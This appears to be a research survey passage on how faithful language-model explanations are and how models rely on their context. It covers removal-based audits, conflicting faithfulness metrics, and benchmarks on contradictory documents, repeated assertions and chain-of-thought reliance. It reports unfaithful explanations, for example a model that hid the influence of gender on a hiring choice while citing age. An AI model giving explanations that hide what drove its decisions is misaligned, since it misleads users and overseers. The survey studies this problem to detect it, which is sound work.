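Highlights rank words, while a written explanation separates the parts of the input that mattered from those that didn't, and it can be wrong about either. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, define the two errors in terms of *concepts*, meaning distinct pieces of information in the input. An explanation is *incomplete* if it leaves out a concept that affected the answer (an omission), and *unsound* if it cites a concept that had no effect (a false claim of use).

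Their opening example comes from earlier work on GPT-3.5. The model had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the experimenters swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Gender clearly affected the choice, but none of the explanations gave it as a reason, so they were incomplete. They cited age in 62% of the original trials and 72% of the swapped ones. The swap doesn't show whether citing age was unsound. Testing that would require changing only the ages.

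Luo and colleagues propose a *removal wrapper*, which stops uncredited concepts from affecting the final answer:

1. Another language model lists the concepts in the question.
2. The main model answers and explains its answer, and the other model marks which concepts the explanation credits.
3. The other model deletes the uncredited concepts from the question.
4. The main model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the user receives this answer with its explanation.

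In the nursing example, the wrapper would delete the genders and query the model again. This changes the answer to fit the explanation, so it can prevent a hidden influence without explaining the original answer.

Luo and colleagues first tested the wrapper on multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options". They selected questions where the hint had changed the model's answer, 100 for Qwen3.5-9B and 86 for Gemma-4-12B. They also ran Mayne and colleagues' prediction test on these questions.

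| Measure | Qwen, before | Qwen, with wrapper | Gemma, before | Gemma, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a concept's effect and how often explanations credit it | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Gain in the prediction test | −0.08 | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.13 |

The negative gains confirm that omissions can ruin predictions when the related questions expose them. For Qwen, though, the margin of error includes zero.

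The higher correlations are less impressive than they look because each item has only two concepts, the question and the hint. Once the wrapper has deleted an uncredited hint, the hint's effect and how often it is credited are both close to zero, while the question normally scores high on both. These two clusters of scores produce a high correlation almost automatically. Luo and colleagues prove that the wrapper also scores 100% by construction on another measure, the share of influential hints acknowledged in the explanation.

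A harder test used 100 questions from BBQ, a dataset designed to bring out social biases. The wrapper's advantage on both measures was within the margin of error for all three models tested. The wrapper reduced Qwen3.5-27B's hidden concepts from 12 to 6. Without the wrapper, this model also had 25 unsound concepts, which the method isn't designed to fix. Qwen3.5-9B had about as many hidden concepts with the wrapper as without it, because its explanations cited different concepts on different runs. The wrapper therefore deleted different things each time, which created new hidden influences.

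Deleting a concept can also change the meaning of the remaining text, as with the ambiguous "He" in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the risk that the second model misreads the reasons given in the explanation.

The same steps could serve as an audit. If a model explains an answer by citing passages 1 and 4 out of ten, an auditor can delete the other eight together and compare the new answer with the original. If the answer changes, and the new one isn't just a refusal, then at least one of the eight affected the original answer and the explanation was incomplete. This test takes one extra run and can detect reliance on a fact that several uncited passages repeat. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that the explanation was complete, because a cited passage may contain the same information as an uncited one. It also doesn't show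 whether the model used passages 1 and 4.

### Different measures, different verdicts

If the measures of faithfulness all captured the same property, training a model to do better on one of them should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a training method called FaithMATE. The method has a model write several chains of thought for a question, scores them with a faithfulness measure, and trains the model to prefer the best one.

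Four of the six measures cut the chain of thought short, insert a mistake, paraphrase part of it or replace it with filler, then check the effect on the answer. A fifth compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the chain. The sixth makes the model unlearn the knowledge in one step of the chain and checks whether the answer changes. The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science and LogiQA on logic.

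Among the four measures that change the chain, training on one raised another in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If scores changed at random, about 36 of the 72 would rise on each dataset. Training on the unlearning measure raised the text-based measures more often, in 24 of 30 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. The LogiQA count of 25 leaves out one Llama setup.

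The worst conflict was between inserted mistakes and paraphrases, where training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. The first measure rewards a model for changing its answer when a mistake is inserted into its reasoning, while the second rewards it for keeping the same answer when the reasoning is only reworded. A model that becomes more responsive to every change in the text will therefore improve on the first and may get worse on the second. FaithMATE can't show which measure is closest to the truth, because there is no reference standard for a model's actual reasoning.

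Shanklin and colleagues showed that two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that such conflicts needn't be measurement errors. They rewrite eight measures as combinations of three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Different choices reflect different interpretations of an explanation, as with the highlighted passage in the Berlin example. A list of importance scores can also be read as predicting how much each change to the input will affect the answer.

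An explanation's purpose can help determine which standards it should meet. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. The stated reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may not omit a principal one. In Luo and colleagues' terms, the notice must be sound, and complete about the principal reasons. These notices are meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants improve or correct their applications.

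These purposes can favour different explanations. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a low income or a recent default, and an applicant has both. As with two copies of a fact, changing one factor at a time would suggest that neither mattered, but the applicant needs to hear about both. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) scored explanations of denied requests against a fixed set of rules. Of the explanations that gave valid advice on how to get a different decision, 23% left out reasons for the denial.

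An auditor has to define which context matters before counting how often explanations omit it. One workable definition is that a unit of supplied context matters if deleting it changes the answer by more than a set amount, with refusals counted separately. The omission rate depends on this definition.

### Auditing with a dependence predictor

Running removal tests on every unit that explanations describe as unused could take thousands of runs. An auditor could instead use a dependence predictor such as Knot to estimate the effect of removing each unit, and flag an explanation if it describes a unit as unused but the predicted effect suggests otherwise. The reliability of these flags depends on how many of the units described as unused actually affect the answer.

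Suppose that 1,000 units are described as unused in explanations, but 100 of them do matter. The predictor flags 80% of the units that matter. This is called its *hit rate* here, rather than the statistical term sensitivity, to avoid confusion with the sensitivity of an answer. The predictor also leaves 80% of the other units unflagged, which is its *specificity*. It therefore flags 80 of the 100 units that matter and 180 of the 900 that don't, so only 80 of its 260 flags, or 31%, are right.

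Taking all the flags at face value would suggest that 26% of the dismissed units matter. The standard correction for an imperfect test is

estimated share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (hit rate + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.26 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.60 = 10%, which is correct. But the correction relies on a hit rate and specificity measured beforehand, usually on familiar data. If specificity falls to 70% on a new task and the auditor doesn't know, the corrected estimate is badly wrong.

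| | Specificity stays at 80% | Specificity falls to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged units that matter | 80 | 80 |
| Flagged units that don't matter | 180 | 270 |
| All flagged units | 260 | 350 |
| Estimate, assuming 80% specificity | 10% | 25% |
| True share | 10% | 10% |

The auditor would report two and a half times the true rate of omissions, even though the explanations were no worse. A fall in the hit rate distorts the estimate much less. If it dropped to 70% and specificity stayed at 80%, the estimate would be 8.3%. Errors in specificity have nine times the effect here because units that don't matter outnumber those that do by nine to one. Specificity could realistically fall, since transfer tests on related probes showed that a cut-off that works on one dataset can flag nearly everything on another.

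The predictor is still useful for deciding what to test. Removal tests on the 260 flagged units would find 80 of the 100 that matter, while tests on 260 random units would find about 26. Even with the lower specificity, testing the 350 flagged units would find 80, compared with 35 at random. Researchers can therefore use a predictor to choose which explanations to test, but they need removal tests to confirm the verdict on each one.

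Removal tests can also replace the fragile correction. The auditor tests a random sample of the flagged units and another of the unflagged ones, then weights the two results by the size of each group. In the original example, about 31% of the flagged units and 2.7% of the unflagged ones would turn out to matter:

0.26 × 0.308 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.10

This works however accurate the predictor is on the new task, because the removal tests measure the errors directly. With 100 tests in each group, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, compared with about 4 for 200 units chosen at random. The gain in precision is small, so the predictor is mainly useful for finding individual omissions.

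An auditor could also catch uncited copies by first deleting all of an answer's uncited units together, as the removal wrapper does, and then using the predictor only where the answer changes. If the 1,000 units came from 100 answers, this first step would take 100 runs. To find false claims of use, the auditor could look for cited units with a low predicted effect and edit them instead of deleting them.

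None of the studies above combines a learned dependence predictor with a check of explanations. Luo and colleagues come closest by deleting what an explanation leaves out, but they have no predictor to choose what to test. Tong and colleagues have a predictor but didn't compare its output with the model's explanations. Combining the two would require choosing a cut-off for Knot's estimates and measuring its hit rate and specificity on units described as unused in explanations. Those rates could differ from the rates for all units, because the wording that leads Knot to predict no effect may also lead a model to leave a unit out of its explanation.

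## Relying on the context and reasoning correctly

Even after finding that an answer depends on passage 1 and that the explanation credits passage 1, an auditor may not know whether the model drew the right conclusion from it. The reasoning behind an answer can be good or bad whether or not the answer depends on the context.

In the table below, *sound inference* means that the answer follows from the information the model used. Logicians also require that information to be true, but keeping truth separate is useful here.

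| | Sound inference | Faulty inference |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the context | The passage reads "The capital of Germany is Munich". The model answers "Munich" with the passage and "Berlin" without it. | The passages give two goals for the home side and one for the visitors. Asked who won, the model answers "the visitors". Without the passages, it says it doesn't know. |
| Does not depend on the context | The only passage is about Berlin's night-life. The model recalls that the capital is Berlin and gives that answer with or without the passage. | Asked whether Germany's capital is its largest city, the model reasons that capitals always are. It answers "yes" with or without the passage. |

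"Munich" is wrong although it follows from the passage, and "yes" is right although the reasoning is bad, so checking the answer doesn't show whether the inference was sound. A removal test doesn't show this either, because deleting the passages changes both answers in the top row and neither in the bottom row. Some of the errors that Brink and colleagues found when a model used the right source may be faulty inferences like the one about the match. Knot's screen for wrong answers doesn't separate such inferences from copied falsehoods.

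Whether the model should have answered "Munich" also depends on its instructions. If the prompt required it to answer only from the passage, the model followed its instructions.

### Deleting the example that an answer needs

Inference is easier to study when the context is supposed to contain everything the answer requires. In a Rosetta Stone puzzle, the solver gets sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, works out the rules, and translates new sentences. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) used 53 such puzzles, with an average of 16 examples each, from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

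They made two altered versions of each puzzle. One lacks a random example, and the other lacks the example with the highest *Question Damage Score*:

D_Q(j) = number of questions that need a word found in example j and in no other example

A question counts as needing a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example scored above zero. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only example 3 contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two of the eight questions need it.

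The experimenters told three commercial models to use only the information in the puzzle and to write "N/A" for any question they could not solve from it. The scores below are the average share of correct answers, with abstentions counted as wrong. An abstention is new if the model had answered the original version of the puzzle.

| Model | Original | Random example deleted | Needed example deleted | New abstentions, random | New abstentions, needed |
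|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.407 | 0.406 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.241 | 0.293 | 10 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.697 | 0.662 | 0 | 2 |

The models rarely abstained, and Claude abstained almost equally often whichever kind of example was missing. Scores fell only slightly, and only Gemini's drop after the targeted deletions was statistically significant. However, a deletion that damages two of eight questions can lower the score by at most 0.25, so a small drop is expected.

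Majmudar and Filatova also showed Gemini each original puzzle with its answers and asked whether those answers were still valid for the altered version. In 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini judged an altered version unsolvable but scored at least as well on it as on the original. For example, its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 0.70 on the original to 0.90 on the altered version.

These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Each score covers a whole puzzle, so the correct answers may be to questions that the deletion didn't affect. Gemini scored zero on both versions of one of the 21 puzzles, which is in Saisiyat. Each model also attempted each version only once, and might have scored differently on a second attempt. Gemini's scores also fell by up to 0.40 on altered puzzles that it had judged solvable. Running the original puzzles several times would show how much the scores vary by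 chance.

A model may answer a damaged question correctly because it memorised the puzzle, which the Olympiad publishes online, or because it already knows the language. Gemini answered everything correctly in the Swedish and Welsh puzzles with or without the needed example, and it probably learned both languages in training. With no examples at all, the models still scored between 0.15 and 0.27, which fits either explanation.

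The third explanation is that the model inferred the answer from what was left. In the Pali puzzle, Gemini answered seven of the eight questions correctly (a score of 0.88) both before and after the deletion, so it must have answered at least one of the two questions that need *hoti*. One of them asks for a translation of "rājo gāmassa devo hoti", and the puzzle supplies the words for king, village and god. A solver who has never seen *hoti* could guess "The king is the god of the village", then use *hoti* in the other question, which asks for the Pali for "The meaning of the world is god". The Question Damage Score doesn't account for this kind of inference because it leaves out the information in the questions themselves.

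It also treats every form of a word as separate. *Samano* ("philosopher") appears only in example 3, so by the definition a third question, "The philosopher sits down", should count as damaged too. But example 4 contains the related form *samane*, and other nouns in the puzzle show which ending a subject takes. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that such clues can make a puzzle solvable when the score classifies it as unsolvable.

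New puzzles would help separate the three explanations. A model can't have memorised a newly written Swedish puzzle, though it may have learned Swedish in training. With a newly invented language, it can only infer the answer or guess. A person would still have to check whether the remaining examples determine the answer, because a model that infers it correctly needn't abstain.

### Correct and incorrect documents

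Documents on the web often contradict one another, and a model then has to select which to rely on. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) collects 920 pairs of web documents about 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as "Can coffee help you lose weight?" In each pair, one document agrees with the scientific evidence and the other contradicts it.

The table gives the accuracy of three of the eight models tested. Meditron3-8B is Llama 3.1 8B trained further on medical text.

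| Documents supplied | Llama 3.1 8B | Meditron3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 82.4% | 77.5% |
| Correct | 70.0% | 91.1% | 97.5% |
| Incorrect | 37.8% | 60.8% | 64.5% |
| Both, correct one first | 59.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Both, incorrect one first | 54.4% | 79.8% | 81.1% |

Zhang and colleagues define two failure rates:

failure to update = answers wrong both without a document and with the correct one / answers wrong without a document

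misled = answers right without a document but wrong with the incorrect one / answers right without a document

| Model | Failure to update | Misled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Meditron3-8B | 38.3% | 31.9% |

Across the benchmark, misleading documents caused far more errors than failures to update did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are more likely to fail by relying too much on what they learned in training than by believing a misleading document, but the two rates they compare have different denominators. Meditron was wrong without a document in only 17.6% of cases, so its failures to update make up 6.7% of all cases, while the answers it changed from right to wrong make up about 26%. (Elsewhere the paper puts this second figure at 23.5%, which would make the misled rate about 29%.)

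Neither rate covers right answers that become wrong after the model reads a *correct* document. This happened in 15.3% of all cases with Llama, or about one in five of the answers it had got right, which is why its accuracy fell. When asked whether cell phones cause cancer, Llama gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 0.72 without a document and 0.57 with the correct one. The documents average over 2,300 words, and the model may have misread them or lost track of the question. A failure to update could have the same cause, so it doesn't necessarily show that the model relied on its memory instead of the document.

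The prompts also make the misled rate harder to interpret. When given a document, the model was told to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge", so a model that repeated a document's false claim was following its instructions, as in the Munich case. Most documents also state or clearly imply the answer, so the benchmark measures which claims a model accepts more than how well it reasons from them.

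### Missing facts or faulty reasoning

A model may answer a science question wrongly because it lacks a fact or because it fails to use it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, answer each question, then extracted general facts from its chain of thought, leaving out anything specific to the question. They gave these facts to two weaker models along with the question. If a model then answers correctly, it had lacked the knowledge, and if it still fails, its reasoning is probably at fault.

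They also trained versions of both models on long chains of thought about mathematics and science. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Setting | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3% | 28.1% |
| With facts from its own chain of thought | 34.2% | 29.1% |
| With facts from DeepSeek-R1 | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| After reasoning training | 40.8% | 39.4% |
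| After reasoning training, with facts from DeepSeek-R1 | 54.5% | 54.7% |

The facts helped more than the training did, and the two gains were roughly additive. For Llama, the facts alone added 15.5 points, the training alone 11.3, and both together 26.6, so the two seem to have corrected largely different errors. Even with both, the models got about 45% of the questions wrong.

A model that benefits from a supplied fact may already have been able to recall it. Li and colleagues took a Qwen model whose reasoning training covered only mathematics and had it answer MMLU-Pro questions. They then extracted facts from its chains of thought and turned them into direct questions. The original Qwen model answered 82.5% of these correctly, about the same as the trained one (81.5%). Yet supplying those facts raised the original model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro to 63.7%, compared with 59.0% when it received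 facts from its own chains of thought. It could apparently recall many of the facts when asked directly, but didn't recall them when answering the MMLU-Pro questions.

This makes removal tests harder to interpret. Deleting a supplied fact could change an answer even though the model can state the fact when asked directly. The answer then depends on the context, but the context serves as a reminder.

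Supplying a model with facts may also help it reason. Telling a student who is stuck on a geometry problem that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees also hints at how to solve it. Li and colleagues reviewed the facts from 300 chains of thought and found none that gave away part of the answer, but they accept that the right facts can narrow the search for a solution. The gain of 12 to 15 points is therefore an upper estimate of how much missing knowledge alone lowered the models' scores.

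They also looked for questions that a model can answer only if it reasons at length. From about 15,600 questions, they kept 1,260 that one of two OpenAI models got wrong with a small reasoning budget and right with a large one. They examined 80 of these failures and attributed 90% to insufficient reasoning. Some questions were probably included by chance, since a model can fail once and succeed on the next attempt without reasoning any better.

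### Repeated and irrelevant text

Text can also change an answer without offering any reason to change it. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, gave six small models a question followed by the same assertion of a different answer, repeated up to 1,000 times. They tracked the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers, before it converts them to probabilities:

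g(N) = score of the asserted answer − score of the original answer, after N repetitions

The model prefers the asserted answer when g(N) is above zero. Hu and colleagues prove, for an idealised transformer with unlimited context, that g(N) approaches a fixed limit as the number of repetitions N grows, because attention takes a weighted average of the text. If a head gives equal weight to ten words of the question and N copies of a one-word assertion, the copies receive 50% of the weight at ten repetitions, 91% at a hundred and 99% at a thousand. After that, more copies hardly change the average. With enough repetitions, the model settles on the asserted answer if the limit is above zero and on its original answer if the limit is below zero.

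Hu and colleagues estimated the limit for each question and compared its sign with what happened after 1,000 repetitions. On average, the estimate was right 80% of the time when the assertion pushed the model from a correct answer to an incorrect one, and 82% when it pushed the other way. But the calculation uses the model's activations on the prompt with all the repetitions, and running that prompt already gives the model's answer. The estimate helps explain why some answers hold, but it can't yet predict which ones will from the question alone.

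Identical copies of a claim add no evidence, so a careful reader would stop reacting to them too. A model can hold on to a wrong answer just as firmly, though, so holding on to an answer isn't a sign of good reasoning. The experiment also provides little evidence about passages that give reasons, which might change an answer that repetition alone could not.

Irrelevant text can lower accuracy even though it doesn't assert a rival answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) placed various sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the raw score for "Berlin".

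| Text placed first | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers did almost as much harm as the false statement about Munich. If the scores of all other words stayed the same, a fall of 2.3 in the score of "Berlin" would divide its odds by ten. A model that had given "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 would still give it 0.91 and answer "Berlin". A fall of this size would change the answer only if the model had been less certain to begin with.

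Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the accuracy loss caused by irrelevant text to about ten attention heads in each of five models, roughly 1% of the total. These heads shift some attention from the question to the irrelevant text. They then add less support for the right answer, mainly because they take less information from the question. Blocking their attention to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average over four tasks, and largely preserved the benefit of helpful passages. Replacing the model's final internal state with the one from a run without the irrelevant text recovered 97.6%, but that requires knowing which text to leave out.

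So a removal test can give an irrelevant passage a substantial score, because deleting it really does change the answer's probability. To check whether a model relies on the right parts of the context, an experimenter can compare two kinds of deletion:

selectivity = average effect of deleting a needed unit − average effect of deleting an irrelevant unit

Suppose the context contains the two passages about goals and a third about the weather, and the question asks for the total number of goals. If a model changes its answer when either goals passage is removed and keeps it when the weather passage is removed, its selectivity is perfect, 1 − 0 = 1. A rough version of this comparison is possible with the linguistics puzzles. Deleting a random example lowered Gemini's average score by 0.033, and deleting a needed one lowered it by 0.068, although some of the random examples were needed too.

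Low selectivity can mean that the model is easily distracted, or just that it can answer without the context. High selectivity means that it relied on the right passages, but it could still have drawn the wrong conclusion from them. For example, a model with perfect selectivity could be given a report of a 2–1 home win and still answer that the visitors won.

### Changing the premises

A better test of inference is to change a fact in the context so that the correct answer becomes one that doesn't appear in the text, and see whether the model gives it. For example, if the context says the home side scored two goals and the away side scored one, changing the two to four tests whether the model can work out that the total is now five. Changing "Berlin" to "Munich" when the city is the answer tests only whether the model copies the new word.

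The new values should also give different answers under correct and incorrect methods. If each side scored two goals, a model that multiplies the scores still gets the right total of four. If the scores are three and two, adding gives five but multiplying gives six. Similarly, if a model says the visitors won a match they lost 2–1, it could be tested on a match they won 3–1. If it then names the home side as the winner, it is using both numbers but reading the result backwards.

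When an experimenter changes a fact in the context, the new answer is easy to determine if the problem is artificial. Majmudar and Filatova describe TreeCut, which generates arithmetic problems from a tree of quantities, so the experimenter knows which statements each answer depends on. With real documents, someone has to work out every consequence of the change, and other passages may repeat the old fact and contradict the new one.

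The model's prior knowledge also complicates the test. If a document says that water boils at 50 degrees at sea level, a model that ignores this may be rejecting a false premise, which is different from failing to reason from it. Using made-up teams and companies avoids this problem, but it also removes the influence of remembered facts, which a model has to deal with in real use. Even a model that answers every altered version correctly may be using a shortcut that happens to work on all of them. More varied changes make this less likely but can't rule it out.

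### Checking the written steps

When a model writes out a chain of thought, a reader or a program can check each step. This can locate the error that led to a wrong answer, such as the false comparison in "one is more than two, so the visitors won". But the answer may not have come from those steps, so the experimenter also needs to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, did this to find out when models use their written reasoning. They expected a model to rely on it more when it can't simply recall the answer. To vary what the models know, they asked the same MMLU questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba, which has far less text online. Half of the subjects mainly require knowledge, such as world religions, and half require reasoning, such as algebra. In one of four experiments, they replaced a word in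 the chain of thought with its opposite and measured

reliance = log p(answer given the original chain) − log p(answer given the altered chain)

On the knowledge questions, the altered word noticeably lowered the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. When it had an effect, the size was about the same in every language. On the reasoning questions, total reliance was about the same across languages. Answers that changed completely show the same pattern. Among knowledge questions with usable responses in both languages, the altered word changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. For reasoning questions, the numbers were 73 and 40.

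These results fit the hypothesis, but one finding is harder to reconcile with it. The models relied more on the chain of thought in languages where they were less confident, but within a language, they relied on it no more for less confident answers than for others. If reliance depends on whether the model can recall a particular fact, one would expect a difference there too. Confidence may be a poor measure of recall here, because it was measured after the models had written their reasoning, when they were nearly certain of most answers. Having the models answer without first writing a chain of thought would measure recall more directly.

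The Yoruba data also require caution. The four models, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters, gave usable responses to 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones. When Resck and colleagues kept only the groups with at least 30 usable responses, the gap between knowledge and reasoning questions shrank to about a quarter of its original size and was no longer statistically significant.

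When a model relies more on its written steps, they become a better guide to where its answer came from, but the reasoning doesn't improve. A model that follows a planted mistake to a wrong answer is relying on faulty text, like one that copies "Munich" from a false passage. A model that keeps its answer despite the mistake may have recalled the answer and ignored the written steps, or it may have noticed the mistake and reasoned correctly around it. The answer is the same in both cases, so an experimenter would need to let the model continue writing and see whether it corrects the mistake.
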